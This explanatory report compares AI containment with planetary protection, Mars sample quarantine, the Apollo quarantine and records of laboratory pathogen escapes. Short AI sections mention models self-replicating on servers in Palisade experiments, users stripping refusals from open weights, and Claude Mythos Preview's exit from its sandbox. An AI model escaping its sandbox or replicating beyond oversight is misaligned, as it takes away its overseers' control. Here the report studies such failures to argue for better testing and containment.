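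NASA chose spores as its indicator of spacecraft cleanliness in the 1960s because they are unusually hard to kill. A treatment that destroys them should destroy most other microbes too. Counting only spores is enough if the other microbes are easier to kill or if their numbers rise and fall with the number of spores. Microbiologists have since found reasons to doubt that either condition holds.

Most microbes never form colonies in a laboratory. The National Academies reported that culturing may miss as many as 99% of the microbes in a population, and concluded that NASA's test probably misses most heat-resistant organisms too. Some may be new to science. *Genomic insights into novel extremotolerant bacteria isolated from the NASA Phoenix mission* describes the sequencing of 215 bacterial isolates from the clean rooms of NASA's Phoenix Mars lander, 53 of which belonged to 26 previously unknown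 species. However, these species were rare and accounted for less than 0.1% of the DNA fragments.

Living cells can also stop growing in culture. Tirumalai, Ali and colleagues (2025) starved a bacterium from a clean-room floor at the Kennedy Space Center and reported the results in *Tersicoccus phoenicis (Actinobacteria), a spacecraft clean room isolate, exhibits dormancy*. The number of cells able to form colonies fell from 50 million per millilitre to fewer than 100 by the fifth day. But the liquid stayed just as cloudy until the sixth day, a sign that the cells were still intact. A protein that wakes dormant cells helped them grow again. This species does not form spores, so the standard test would probably miss it even when it was active.

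At least one fungus can survive heat better than tough bacterial spores. Chander, Burr and colleagues (2026), in *Survival of NASA-cleanroom microbial isolates under simulated space and Martian conditions*, tested fungi from the rooms where NASA assembled its Mars 2020 mission. After two hours at 125°C, which is within the 110°C to 126°C range in NASA's guidelines for dry heat, about one in 1,000 cells of *Aspergillus calidoustus* survived, compared with one in 10,000 spores of a notably tough bacterium. Engineers who calibrated their heating on that bacterium would underestimate the surviving fungus about tenfold. Five minutes at 150°C killed everything, but many electronic parts are sensitive to heat.

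The fungus would still have trouble on Mars. A day of simulated Martian sunlight, cold and thin air killed all of it, but some cells survived the cold and thin air without the sunlight, so a cell in a crack or under dust might last longer. Chander and colleagues did not show that the fungus could grow there, and the formula depends on whether it can. *Effects of simulated space environmental conditions on cleanroom microbes* similarly criticizes the spore test because a colony count does not show whether any of the microbes could live on the target world, or whether an alcohol wipe would remove them.

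### Two lapses

NASA broke its own plan for the Curiosity rover, launched in November 2011. The rover's drill bits were supposed to stay in a sterile box until it reached Mars. Engineers worried that a rough landing might damage the mechanism for loading them, so they opened the box and fitted one bit to the drill before launch. Catharine Conley, then NASA's planetary protection officer, learned of this too late to have the work redone. NASA moved the mission to a less strict category and barred the rover from special regions. The engineers had a sensible reason, and the new category kept the mission formally within the rules, but the officer responsible for the standard had no practical way to enforce it so close to launch.

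In the second case, the private lander Beresheet, built for the Israeli non-profit SpaceIL, crashed on the Moon in April 2019. It was carrying thousands of dried tardigrades, microscopic animals known for surviving extreme conditions. The Arch Mission Foundation, an American non-profit, had added them to an archive of human knowledge on board. The foundation's co-founder later said it had not told SpaceIL about them.

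The harm was probably negligible, because the tardigrades cannot multiply on the Moon, which has no liquid water on its surface. COSPAR also sets no limit on living organisms there. The lapse matters because the same concealment could have happened on a mission to Mars.

Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, each state is responsible for what its companies and private groups do in space, and must authorise and continually supervise them. COSPAR can only ask teams to share their plans before launch and report on their methods within six months after it. It cannot inspect a spacecraft or punish anyone. *Toward “Safe” Chemicals and Materials on Mars* points out that the treaty has 118 parties but does not define "harmful contamination". A standard therefore reaches a private group only if a government adopts it and then learns what is on board, and in Beresheet's case a supplier did not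 pass that information on.

### Is Mars overprotected?

Critics have called the Mars rules excessive since the 1960s. In 1967, one group of American scientists argued that microbes trapped inside a spacecraft would almost never get out, and would almost never reproduce if they did. Another group suggested that the United States could relax its standards because an unsterilised Soviet probe, Zond 2, might already have hit Mars.

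Sagan and colleagues replied that the two arguments conflict, because if contamination is so unlikely, Zond 2 probably did not cause any. If it is likely enough to worry about, they argued, one careless mission does not excuse others. They put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted looser rules, because the consequences of a mistake could be enormous. If nothing limited its growth, a microbe that divided only once a month could populate Martian soil as densely as microbes populate Earth's in under a decade. They also proposed giving the Soviet Union batteries that could withstand sterilisation, a cheap way to help it comply.

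Fairén and Schulze-Makuch (2013) revived the criticism in *The overprotection of Mars*. Fairén said that protection could easily double the cost of a mission to search for life, according to Scientific American's *Is NASA Too Worried about Contaminating Mars?*. They also argued that meteorites or earlier spacecraft had probably already carried Earth bacteria to Mars, and that any native microbes would easily outcompete the poorly adapted arrivals. Schulze-Makuch repeated the claim that Earth bacteria had probably already reached Mars in Smithsonian magazine's *It's Time to Loosen Planetary Protection Rules for Mars*.

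Conley answered that scientists who bring Earth material along may mistake stowaways for alien life. Her reply answers much of the case, because even if meteorites took bacteria to Mars long ago, researchers would still need to tell their descendants from microbes that arrived on last year's lander. The argument about competition fails if Mars has habitable places but no native life, since newcomers would have no rivals. In 2017, Conley and John Rummel, who had held the same NASA post before her, added that Curiosity's chemistry laboratory had already detected contamination from Earth strong enough to mask possible Martian signals.

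Fairen, Parro and colleagues (2018) called these replies "unconvincing" in *Is Searching for Martian Life a Priority for the Mars Community?* and argued that such reasoning explains why nobody has looked for living organisms on Mars in recent decades. They have a point about the incentives. The rules are strictest where life is most likely, so a team can save money by going where it is less likely. Curiosity lost access to special regions because of one drill bit. The National Academies acknowledged in 2021 that missions had investigated only "slightly" whether anything lives on the surface of Mars today.

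The official American position had already moved partway towards the critics by 1992, when the National Research Council judged that Earth microbes were so unlikely to grow on Mars that preventing their spread no longer justified severe sterilisation by itself. The council kept the cleaning rules mainly to protect later experiments from false signals. By that reasoning, the 30-spore limit is easier to defend than the 300,000-spore limit, because it applies to instruments whose results a stray microbe could distort and to places where it might grow.

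Astronauts will carry far more microbes than any robot, and *Space Research Ethics* argues that the Mars rules will become obsolete as soon as a person walks on the planet. COSPAR says its goals stay the same for crewed missions, but concedes that crews cannot work entirely inside closed systems and that nobody can specify every microbe they bring. *What We Could Lose by Trying to Make Mars Habitable* (2026) criticises the policy as too narrow because it does not explicitly cover deliberate attempts to change the whole Martian environment.

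### The lesson for AI

An indicator test is only as useful as its ability to predict the feared outcome, and spore counts are weak predictors of growth on Mars. Applying this to AI is an inference, but Palisade's server experiments support it, because neither a model's hacking skill nor its refusals reliably indicated whether it could replicate. A model that refuses only some wordings of a request is like a dormant bacterium, which forms no colonies until conditions change. Developers who set a limit for AI replicators should therefore test, under varied conditions, whether copies run and make further copies, and check any simpler test against those results.

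## How would samples that might contain life be held on Earth?

A sample from Mars would stay sealed from the time a rover collected it until scientists judged it safe or sterilised it. Throughout, the chance of releasing a single unsterilised particle, even one as small as a virus, would have to stay below one in a million. These rules for restricted Earth return are untested, because no spacecraft has brought a sample back from Mars. The most detailed plan to bring one back, a joint programme of NASA and the European Space Agency (ESA), lost the support of the US Congress in January 2026.

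### From Mars to the laboratory door

NASA's Perseverance rover drills rock cores of 10 to 25 grams from the top 7 centimetres of the Martian surface and seals each one in a tube. Under a joint plan between NASA and Europe, a lander would pack the tubes into a container, and a small rocket would carry the container into orbit around Mars. A European spacecraft would catch it there and bring it to Earth.

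The tubes enclose the rock, but dust would cling to the outside of the container. COSPAR therefore tells mission teams to "break the chain of contact" with Mars, which means sterilising or enclosing everything that unsterilised Martian material has touched. At NASA's request, Nagaraja, Domagal-Goldman and colleagues, in *Independent Scientific Review of Biological Assumptions and Planned Ultraviolet Treatment*, examined how the joint programme would do this. The programme's engineers predicted that up to 36 milligrams of dust would settle on the container. Ultraviolet lamps would irradiate the dust in flight, and a mechanism would then seal the container inside a second vessel. The engineers wanted containment to hold even if the container, the lamps or the second vessel failed.

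The reviewers found the plan scientifically sound but worried that a microbe shaded by a dust grain might survive the ultraviolet light. They asked for an independent check of the dust estimate, a sensor to confirm that the lamps were working and a backup plan in case they failed. They also wanted tests showing that the light cut the number of resistant microbes at least a millionfold. Relying on ultraviolet light was a major change from earlier recommendations, which favoured intense heat. Conditions in orbit may also help. *Biocidal Conditions in Low-Mars-Orbit Can Inactivate Bioburden on External Mars Spacecraft Surfaces* reports that they can inactivate microbes on outer surfaces and dust within a few Martian days.

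COSPAR's policy is to abandon the sample if its containment seems to have failed and the crewless spacecraft cannot sterilise it. The spacecraft must not return to Earth or to the Moon, which COSPAR protects so that people can travel freely between the two. The mission team does not make the final decision alone. In the United States, the White House science office must review the mission, and the president's office must authorise it if the possible harm is particularly serious or long-lasting.

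COSPAR also forbids a destructive impact on landing. A parachute would soften the landing, but parachutes can fail, as they did in 2004 when NASA's Genesis capsule hit the Utah desert carrying samples of solar wind. Because the Mars capsule would have to survive a parachute failure anyway, NASA's designers left the parachute out and planned a hard landing in Utah. Missions that return asteroid samples under the unrestricted rules use parachutes. After the Mars capsule lands, a recovery team would enclose it in a sealed case and take it to a special laboratory.

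Legal responsibility becomes less clear once the samples reach a laboratory. If the capsule contaminated its landing site, the state that launched it would owe unlimited compensation under a 1971 convention on damage by space objects. The European Science Foundation's *Mars Sample Return backward contamination* (2012) points out that a later leak from a laboratory might not count as damage by a space object.

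### Where one in a million came from

From the late 1990s, the release limit applied to particles at least 0.2 micrometres across (a micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre). Participants in an American workshop had estimated that the smallest free-living cell would measure about 0.25 micrometres. A cell needs room for its genes and for the machinery that makes proteins, and the participants calculated that a cell 0.05 micrometres wide could hold only eight genes.

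Microbiologists then found smaller cells, including bacteria from 120,000-year-old Greenland ice that passed through a 0.1-micrometre filter. The European Science Foundation's study group was also concerned about viruses and gene transfer agents, which are virus-like particles that carry random pieces of one microbe's DNA into another, sometimes of an unrelated species. If Mars has life resembling Earth's, it probably has viruses and might have gene transfer agents.

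| Diameter in micrometres | What it marks |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | Release limit before 2012 |
| 0.12 | Thinnest free-living microbe known in 2012 |
| 0.05 | Upper end of the range in which experts may grant an exception |
| 0.03 | Smallest known gene transfer agent |
| 0.017 | Smallest known virus |
| 0.01 | Release limit proposed in 2012 |

Under the 2012 standard, the chance of releasing even one unsterilised particle of 0.01 micrometres or larger must be below one in a million. If engineers cannot meet this requirement, independent experts may accept the release of one particle of up to 0.05 micrometres, but only if a smaller size limit is not achievable at reasonable cost. The group allowed no exception for larger particles, which might contain a free-living microbe.

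Viruses need a host, so a Martian virus would have to infect an Earth organism it had never adapted to, or arrive with a living Martian host. The group considered the risk from viruses and gene transfer agents almost negligible, but could not show that it was zero.

The one-in-a-million probability has a weaker scientific basis than the particle size. The European Science Foundation traces it to a 1973 notice in which American regulators treated a risk that small as essentially zero, apparently without consulting many experts. Other regulators adopted the figure for different purposes, so it can mean a lifetime risk of cancer in one rule and a yearly risk of death in another. The foundation's group kept the figure because it had become the usual standard for excellent risk management.

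The standard does have one clear advantage over the calculation for outbound spacecraft, which depends on an unknown chance of growth. In simplified form, the risk from a returned sample is

$$P_{\text{harm}} = P_{\text{release}} \times P_{\text{life}} \times P_{\text{damage}}.$$

Here $P_{\text{life}}$ is the chance that the released material contains something alive, and $P_{\text{damage}}$ is the chance that this organism then survives and does harm. Nobody can estimate these probabilities, but neither can exceed 1, so if $P_{\text{release}}$ is below one in a million, the risk of harm is too. Engineers can calculate the chance of release from the design, although they may overlook ways it could fail.

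*2025 ESF MSR study* (Stoll, 2026) reported that a review for ESA left both size limits and the probability in place. ESA applies the standard to the first 100 years after a sample leaves Mars. The reviewers changed some of the reasoning, however. They recommended that particle size reflect what can carry an organism, such as a dust grain, and not just the organism itself. They also weakened the earlier assumption that microbes from extreme environments do not cause disease, since some might threaten people with weak immune systems. If scientists confirmed signs of life on Mars before the samples returned, the reviewers would want an immediate reassessment.

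They thought Perseverance's samples were very unlikely to contain living organisms, because the rover cannot drill deep enough to reach material shielded from radiation. They still found no reason to relax the precautions.

### Keeping Mars in and Earth out

A laboratory for Mars samples has to keep any organisms in the samples from escaping and also keep dust and microbes from getting in. Laboratories for dangerous germs prevent escape by keeping their air pressure lower than the pressure outside, so that air flows in through any leak. Clean rooms prevent contamination by keeping their pressure higher than the pressure outside, so that air flows out.

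The European Science Foundation recommended treating the samples from the start as Risk Group 4, the World Health Organization's class for the most dangerous germs, which cause serious disease, spread easily and usually have no effective treatment. Sessions, Magnabosco and colleagues (2025) warn in *Planning considerations related to contamination control for the return and analysis* that contamination from Earth could also mimic a Martian signal or hide one. The rocks probably contain only tens of parts per million of organic carbon, so even a trace of contamination could matter. COSPAR adds that a false alarm could keep a harmless sample locked up and lead to needlessly strict rules for later missions.

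One solution is a double-walled cabinet. The pressure inside the cabinet might be 50 pascals below the room's, and the pressure in the gap between the walls 100 pascals below the room's. Air then leaks into the gap from both sides, and pumps draw it out through fine filters. As long as the pumps keep running, Martian particles don't reach the room and microbes from the room don't reach the sample. Designers can do the same for a whole building by surrounding a clean laboratory with a low-pressure corridor.

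A laboratory for holding these samples would be expensive and slow to build, so it should do only work that cannot be done elsewhere. Meyer and colleagues, a science planning group for the joint programme, recommended doing most research in ordinary laboratories, on samples already judged safe. The containment laboratory would do only studies that could not wait and that would be spoiled by sterilising the sample. The group wanted preparations to begin immediately, even if the samples were delayed.

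### Deciding whether a sample is safe

A sample in which nothing grows could still contain life. As with spore counts, many living microbes might not grow when tested, and nobody knows what a Martian microbe would need. McDonnell, Teece and colleagues (2026), in *Mars sample return campaign*, concluded that no practical set of tests could rule out living microbes. They proposed a three-step protocol that looks for chemical traces of life instead, which NASA and ESA are now considering.

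Scientists would first measure how much the rock varies within and between tubes, which determines how many pieces they need to test. They would then compare the organic molecules in each piece with the "abiotic baseline", the mixture that chemistry without life would produce. *The Abiotic Background as a Central Component of a Sample Safety Assessment* (Teece, Beaty and colleagues, 2025) describes this comparison, which uses several techniques and consumes little of the sample. The comparison works because living things build large structures from a small set of parts and so leave a less varied mixture than lifeless chemistry does. The method assumes that Martian life would be based on carbon.

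If the molecules suggest life, the third step is to find out whether the life is recent and whether it came from Mars. Ancient organic matter has usually broken into fragments, so longer intact chains may be recent. Researchers would read the sequence of any DNA-like or protein-like chains and compare it with known sequences from Earth. They would skip the usual step of copying DNA before reading it, because copying could also multiply contamination and would work only if Martian life used similar DNA.

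| Result | What happens to the sample |
|---|---|
| Chemistry without life explains the molecules | Release, once the results pass a statistical threshold |
| Signs of ancient life but none of living organisms | Release may be possible on the same condition |
| Recent life from Earth | No further hazard tests may be necessary |
| Recent life that may be Martian | Continued containment and further safety tests |
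| Unclear | Continued containment while a panel of experts decides what to do next |

After each test, scientists would update the probability that a sample contains life and compare it with the threshold. Suppose, for example, that there is a 1% chance that a tube contains recent life, and that each test would detect it half the time. If ten independent tests find nothing, the chance falls to about 1 in 100,000. For a second tube with a starting estimate of 1 in 10,000, the same results would reduce the chance to about 1 in 10 million. With a threshold of one in a million, the first tube would stay in containment and the second could leave, even though their test results were the same. The protocol therefore depends partly on a judgement about how likely life on Mars is.

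A sample must stay in containment until it passes safety testing or is sterilised by a proven process. COSPAR calls this an "absolute precondition" for distributing any part of the sample. It concedes, however, that it may be impossible to prove that a process works on unknown life without first studying the evidence for that life. Heat and radiation should destroy organisms with a chemistry like ours, but organisms with a very different chemistry might be harder to kill. Containment is therefore the safer default when the evidence is unclear.

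### China's plan

China's Tianwen-3 mission may return samples first. COSPAR (2025) reported in a December presentation that two spacecraft would launch between 2028 and 2030 and that the mission's overall design was similar to the NASA–ESA plan. The China Academy of Space Technology, a state-owned spacecraft builder, had told COSPAR's panel that all its protection measures followed the policy.

The presentation gives no release probability, container design or testing protocol that outsiders could check. These details matter because China plans to drill about two metres down, where rock shields any organisms from radiation. Samples from that depth would be more likely to contain living organisms than Perseverance's, by the reasoning of ESA's reviewers.

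### Objections to bringing samples back

In 2025, Siqueira-Batista and Gómez urged mission planners to pay more attention to biosafety. Whetsel, Levine and colleagues largely agreed in *Reply to Siqueira-Batista and Gómez* (2025). They endorsed "assured containment" of all unsterilised Martian material and said it had always been central to NASA's and ESA's planning. In Stanford News' *Stanford’s Scott Hubbard contributed to new ‘planetary quarantine’ report*, Hubbard, a former director of NASA's Ames Research Center, said an infectious organism was extremely unlikely, but that laboratories would treat the samples like the Ebola virus "until proven safe".

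These replies do not answer critics who would rather leave the samples on Mars. The European Science Foundation considered a strict precautionary rule that prohibits an activity unless its supporters can show it poses no appreciable risk. Nobody can show this for a Mars sample, so the rule would have prohibited the mission. The foundation instead chose a rule requiring the best available technology. But ESA had asked it how reliable containment should be, not whether the scientific benefits justified exposing everyone on Earth to a small risk that nobody can calculate. The foundation did recommend communicating openly about the benefits and uncertainties, since people tend to worry more about risks they have not chosen and that scientists poorly understand.

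The precautions are justified despite the objection that meteorites have carried Martian rock to Earth for billions of years. Microbes in a meteorite must survive a violent ejection from Mars and usually a very long exposure to radiation, while a spacecraft would protect them from both. Fairen and colleagues think that any Martian microbes may already have arrived in meteorites, but they still want to keep the rules for returned samples.

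### Holding back AI models

The same reasoning suggests that AI developers should publish a model's weights only if there is good evidence that the model cannot spread dangerously, because they cannot recall the weights later. Unlike scientists studying Mars samples, developers can test a model repeatedly without using it up. But they have no equivalent of proven sterilisation, since users can remove an open-weight model's refusals. Developers should also decide before testing what result would permit release and who will judge an unclear result, so that commercial pressure does not determine the decision afterwards.

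## How often has high containment failed?

Laboratories and vaccine factories let dangerous organisms out into their surroundings at least 12 times between 2000 and 2021. The failure rate is unknown because nobody knows how many laboratories handled the same organisms without an escape, or how many escapes went unreported. Even so, 12 escapes is far more than the one-in-a-million standard for Mars samples would allow. The closest precedent for handling those samples is NASA's quarantine of the Apollo astronauts, which would probably have failed if there had been any life on the Moon.

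### The Apollo quarantine

In July 1964, American scientists and officials met to discuss whether astronauts might bring living organisms back from the Moon. According to the National Academies' *A History of the Lunar Receiving Laboratory*, they could not rule it out. They recommended isolating the astronauts for at least three weeks and examining the rocks behind "absolute biological barriers". NASA built the Lunar Receiving Laboratory in Houston to do both, and a committee from several government departments oversaw the precautions.

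The original plan was to lift the capsule onto an aircraft carrier with the astronauts still sealed inside, and to open it only after connecting it to a quarantine unit on board. In October 1966, planners found that no American carrier had a crane strong enough to lift the capsule safely in high seas, so the astronauts would have to open the hatch while it floated in the ocean. The committee accepted the change, reasoning that the capsule's air system would filter out microbes on the way home and that the astronauts could put on sealed garments before climbing out. It took little account of the Moon dust that would be lying in the cabin.

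The committee reconsidered in 1968 after learning that the capsule would also release cabin air into the atmosphere at 10,000 feet during descent. NASA calculated that a filter for this air would weigh 30 pounds and decided that was too heavy. Apollo Explorer's *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, a copy of NASA's official history, describes a longer dispute about the vent that gave the crew fresh air after splashdown. The committee wanted the recovery team to attach a filter to it, but NASA's Houston centre objected that a filter would weaken the ventilation and that attaching one in a rough sea would endanger the swimmers.

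In April 1969, the committee's chairman, David Sencer, warned the head of NASA that if lunar organisms could escape during the recovery, the rest of the quarantine was useless. But the committee asked for a filter on the first mission only if fitting one would not delay the landing.

NASA's guidelines put human life ahead of quarantine. Its staff planned to break quarantine if the capsule began to sink, if the crew's quarters caught fire or if an astronaut had a medical emergency that the laboratory could not treat. An astronaut desperately ill with a lunar infection would also have met the last condition, so the plan allowed the release of a patient with the kind of infection that the quarantine was meant to contain.

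The laboratory was not ready either. Outside experts reported in February 1969 that it had faulty equipment, too few technicians and inadequate procedures for biological testing. *Lunar Receiving Laboratory Project History* (Mangus and Larsen, 2004) describes a rehearsal that spring in which the gloves that technicians used to reach into the sample chamber kept developing holes. Some scientists had suggested checking the building for leaks with a live disease organism, but managers in Houston objected on scientific and ethical grounds, and nobody ran the test. After another rehearsal in June, the month before Apollo 11 launched, the technical staff thought the results were as poor as before, but the interim director called the rehearsal a success and certified the laboratory.

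NASA's *Apollo 11 Mission Report* (1971) states that the recovery did not compromise the planned quarantine techniques. This is roughly true, but the plan itself included opening the hatch at sea. The report also says that both moonwalkers were very dirty when they took off their helmets and could not remove the dust under their fingernails. The swimmers scrubbed the area around the hatch with iodine disinfectant, soaked their equipment for half an hour and then sank it.

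More failures followed in Houston:

- A photo technician picked up a film magazine that had fallen on the lunar surface and got black dust all over his hand. He was already in quarantine.
- A glove burst on the sample chamber. White (1976), in *Apollo Experience Report*, explains that new outer gloves had arrived two weeks before launch, too late for testing. They began to fall apart the first time anyone handled a sample container, and the inner glove gave way five days after the first container arrived. Two technicians went into quarantine.
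- A steam steriliser leaked and exposed four more people, according to Apollo Explorer.

NASA counted 20 people on its medical support teams who were exposed, directly or indirectly, to lunar material. The Deccan Herald's article on later research puts the number of exposed workers at 24. None of them fell ill.

White maintains that the quarantine barrier held when the glove burst. This is reasonable, because the chamber held a near-vacuum and air rushed in rather than out. However, the vacuum did not help with the steriliser. On the next mission, Apollo 12, a cut glove exposed 11 people. According to the National Academies' history, others left before guards arrived to enforce the quarantine.

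In a 2023 paper in the journal *Isis*, the historian Dagomar Degroot concluded that likely lunar microbes would have infected the astronauts, entered the Pacific and escaped from the laboratory. IFLScience quotes him as saying, "The quarantine protocol looked like a success only because it was not needed." The case for this is strongest at splashdown, because the crew opened a dusty capsule in the Pacific and even a perfect laboratory could not have contained any microbes released there. Officials had known about that weakness for nearly three years.

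### SARS, foot-and-mouth and brucellosis

Laboratories that hold known germs provide better evidence than Apollo, because an escape can make somebody ill. The epidemic of SARS, a severe lung disease, ended in July 2003. Over the next nine months, new infections began in laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) lists one case and 84 exposed people in Singapore, one case and 74 exposed in Taiwan, and 11 cases and 747 exposed in Beijing. It attributes all three incidents to errors in procedure. The Taiwanese researcher caught the virus in a laboratory with the highest safety level, according to *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*.

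In Beijing, researchers took virus that they believed they had killed into an ordinary laboratory. One of the people infected as a result passed the disease to her mother, who died. In 2015, the US Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah was found to have made the same kind of mistake, shipping live anthrax that it had failed to kill completely. A strong outer barrier doesn't prevent this kind of release, because staff take the material through it themselves, believing it is harmless. Dhawan, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Determinants of fatalities and secondary transmission in laboratory pathogen incidents, 1900-2025*, found that inadequate inactivation contributed both to deaths and to outbreaks of five or more cases.

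The 2007 leak at Pirbright, in southern England, had a different cause. A research institute and a vaccine company shared the site, and both worked with foot-and-mouth disease virus, which infects cattle, sheep and pigs. Contaminated wastewater leaked from old, damaged drains on its way to final treatment. Investigators thought heavy rain had then brought the virus to the surface and construction lorries had carried infected mud past nearby farms. Over the next two months the disease reached eight farms. An official review put the cost at £47 million for the government and about £100 million for the livestock industry. People at the site had worried about the drains for years, but the two organisations and the government had not found the money to replace them.

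By far the largest escape in Blacksell and colleagues' list came from a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, in 2019. The factory had used expired disinfectant, and 10,528 people caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease that people usually get from farm animals.

### A count without a denominator

Blacksell and colleagues found reports of 309 laboratory infections, eight of them fatal, and 16 escapes. In 12 of the escapes, the organism got past the laboratory's outer barrier. We can learn little about high containment from the infections, because half of them came from a single kind of *Salmonella*, mostly in teaching and clinical laboratories, and only three involved germs in the most dangerous risk group.

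Calculating a failure rate requires dividing these numbers by the number of laboratories and the years they operated, a figure Blacksell and colleagues did not have. An American survey in 1951 came closer, finding 1,342 infections across about 5,000 laboratories, or about one for every four. But that is not a yearly rate, and laboratory practice has changed greatly since the days when workers pipetted cultures by mouth.

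The numerator, the number of infections, is also unreliable. *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025) covered three more years than Blacksell and colleagues and found 712 infections, more than twice as many. Blacksell and colleagues found three Canadian infections in almost 22 years, but *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine incidents that led to infection in six years. Blacksell and colleagues therefore missed at least two-thirds of the Canadian incidents in those six years, even though Canada has a national reporting system. Many countries require no reporting at all, according to Chatham House's *The hidden scale of laboratory accidents* (2023).

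Severe cases are more likely to reach a journal or a newspaper, so some of the missing incidents were probably minor, and the reported ones make a typical incident look more dangerous than it is. Dhawan, Lim and colleagues analysed a larger set of 1,126 incidents since 1900, of which 7.2% involved a death and 13.1% an outbreak. These are shares of known incidents, so they do not measure how likely an accident is. In the same analysis, incidents in better-protected facilities were less likely to turn out badly, which suggests that higher containment works.

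### Escapes from trials

Some of the most damaging escapes came from field trials and private experiments, where the barriers were much weaker. Around 1869, the amateur entomologist Étienne Léopold Trouvelot was raising spongy moths at his house in Medford, Massachusetts, apparently hoping to produce silk. Some escaped, though accounts differ on how. The state did not begin a serious control campaign until 1890, when caterpillars were already stripping the town's trees. The species is still spreading through North America.

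In 1956 the geneticist Warwick Kerr imported African honeybees to Brazil to breed a bee better suited to the tropics. He fitted his hives with screens that let worker bees through but held back the larger queens. In 1957 a visiting beekeeper took the screens off, apparently without knowing what they were for, and 26 colonies flew away with their queens. Their descendants reached Texas in 1990.

Australian scientists tested rabbit calicivirus as a way to control wild rabbits. They ran the trial in fenced pens on Wardang Island, about four kilometres off the coast of South Australia. In 1995 the virus escaped the pens and then the island, and by the end of October it was killing rabbits hundreds of kilometres inland. Flying insects probably carried it past the fences and across the sea, which were much better barriers against rabbits than against insects.

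We cannot estimate from these cases how often trials fail. People remember them because the organisms became established, and soon forget trials where nothing escaped or where the few escapees died out. The cases do show how much a small release can lead to. In the moth case, the authorities also took two decades to respond.

### What caused the failures

Many of these failures had more than one cause, but they can be sorted roughly as follows.

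| Cause | Examples |
|---|---|
| Equipment | Apollo's gloves and steriliser; Pirbright's drains |
| Procedure | SARS infections; live anthrax shipments; Lanzhou's expired disinfectant; removal of the screens from Kerr's hives |
| Override to protect people | Apollo's open hatch and unfiltered vents |
| Unforeseen route | Insects leaving Wardang Island; muddy lorries leaving Pirbright |

Procedural error is the most common cause of escapes in the modern record. Blacksell and colleagues give a cause for 11 of the 16 escapes they list, and it was procedural error in all but one, Pirbright. But the label is broad, covering everything from poor training to vials of smallpox forgotten in a cold store, and an investigator can nearly always find a rule that somebody broke. Blacksell and colleagues also cite a survey of laboratories at the two highest safety levels in which most incidents involved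 failures of infrastructure or equipment, so procedural errors may account for a smaller share where containment is strictest.

Their list has no category for overrides. If staff caused an escape by opening a door to save a colleague, it would probably count as a procedural error, if anyone reported it. The evidence for this cause therefore comes mostly from Apollo, where the override happened without an emergency. Planners decided in advance to put the crew's safety first and built the exception into the recovery.

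### One in a million on paper

ESA's one-in-a-million limit for Mars samples covers 100 years, so it averages one in 100 million per year. A target a hundred times looser would allow one escape per million laboratory-years. At that rate, about 550,000 laboratories would be expected to produce 12 escapes in just under 22 years. The world has perhaps a few thousand high-containment laboratories, so their actual escape rate was probably around a hundred times the looser target, or more. Some of the 12 escapes came from vaccine factories, which inflates this estimate, but leaving out unreported escapes lowers it.

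This doesn't show that engineers miscalculate the reliability of their filters and seals. Suppose a facility has three barriers, each with a 1% chance of failing during some operation. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is

$$0.01^3 = 0.000001,$$

or one in a million. Now suppose there is also a 1-in-1,000 chance that something bypasses all three at once: a fire forces an evacuation, say, or someone carries out a sample that they wrongly believe is dead. The total chance of an escape becomes

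$$0.001 + 0.999 \times 0.01^3 \approx 0.001.$$

The facility is now about a thousand times more likely to fail than a calculation from its barriers alone would suggest. A fourth barrier of the same quality would cut the calculated risk to 1 in 100 million but barely change the real risk. Most of the effort should go into reducing that 1 in 1,000 risk, which is also the hardest for engineers to estimate because it depends on what people do under pressure and on routes that nobody has thought of.

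A laboratory for Mars samples would have better equipment than Apollo's, and its staff could draw on decades of experience. It would still need rules for medical emergencies and fires. According to McGill University, Frederick Moxley and Anthony Ricciardi argue that no existing facility on Earth can guarantee absolute containment, and they propose studying such material in a laboratory on the Moon. The distance would help guard against unforeseen escape routes, and a vacuum is a much better barrier than four kilometres of sea. But people would still have to travel home from the Moon, and a sick or injured scientist would present the same dilemma as a sick astronaut in 1969.

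The same gap probably exists for AI, although this is an inference. A developer can test how often a model breaks out of a sealed test environment, but that test doesn't cover human decisions, such as an engineer opening a network connection to rescue a stalled job or a team moving a model to a less secure system because an evaluation rated it harmless. Developers have a large advantage over laboratories because software can record every run automatically. If they published the number of runs alongside each escape, such as Claude Mythos Preview's exit from its sandbox, outsiders could calculate the failure rate, which biologists have never been able to do.

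## How much gets past a border, and how much of it takes hold?

A border has to let people and goods through, so border agencies set limits on the pests that may come with them. Even well-run borders don't stop everything that exceeds those limits. In New Zealand, about 1% of air passengers still break biosecurity rules after airport screening. Almost half the samples in one large study of ships' ballast water exceeded an international limit on living organisms. Most organisms that get through die out, but if enough arrive, some will eventually establish a population, even if each one's chance is tiny.

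### Killing 99.9968% of the insects

Fruit flies lay their eggs inside fruit, where inspectors can't easily see them, so importing countries often require exporters to chill, heat or fumigate the fruit. The strictest common standard is probit 9, proposed by Baker in 1939, which requires a treatment to kill 99.9968% of the pests. The name comes from a statistical scale on which 5 means half the insects die and each further point is one standard deviation.

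*Pest risk assessment of Amyelois transitella for the European Union* translates the standard into 32 survivors per million insects, though the number could range from 29 to 136. To show that a treatment is this good, researchers must treat 93,616 insects without a single survivor, as Wright, Wyatt and colleagues (2023) explain in *Improved statistical methods for estimating infestation rates in quarantine research*. If a share $s$ of insects can survive the treatment, the chance that all $n$ insects in a trial die is

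$$(1 - s)^n.$$

With $s = 0.000032$ and $n = 93{,}616$, this is about 5%. A team that finds no survivors can therefore be 95% confident that the true survival rate is no higher than 32 per million. Some countries accept a trial of 30,000 insects, which demonstrates a kill rate of 99.99%. In *Phosphine-Assisted Forced Hot-Air Treatment for Phytosanitary Disinfestation of Bactrocera correcta*, heat killed all of an estimated 35,076 fruit fly eggs in mangoes, but this gave only about 67% confidence that the treatment met probit 9.

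The number of treated insects is often an estimate too. Nobody can see how many eggs a fruit contains, so researchers leave some fruit untreated and count the insects that emerge. From the same 25 untreated mangoes, Wright and colleagues calculated 22 insects per fruit with an internationally recommended formula and 110 with their own. To reach 93,616 insects, a team would need about 4,300 mangoes by the first estimate and about 850 by the second.

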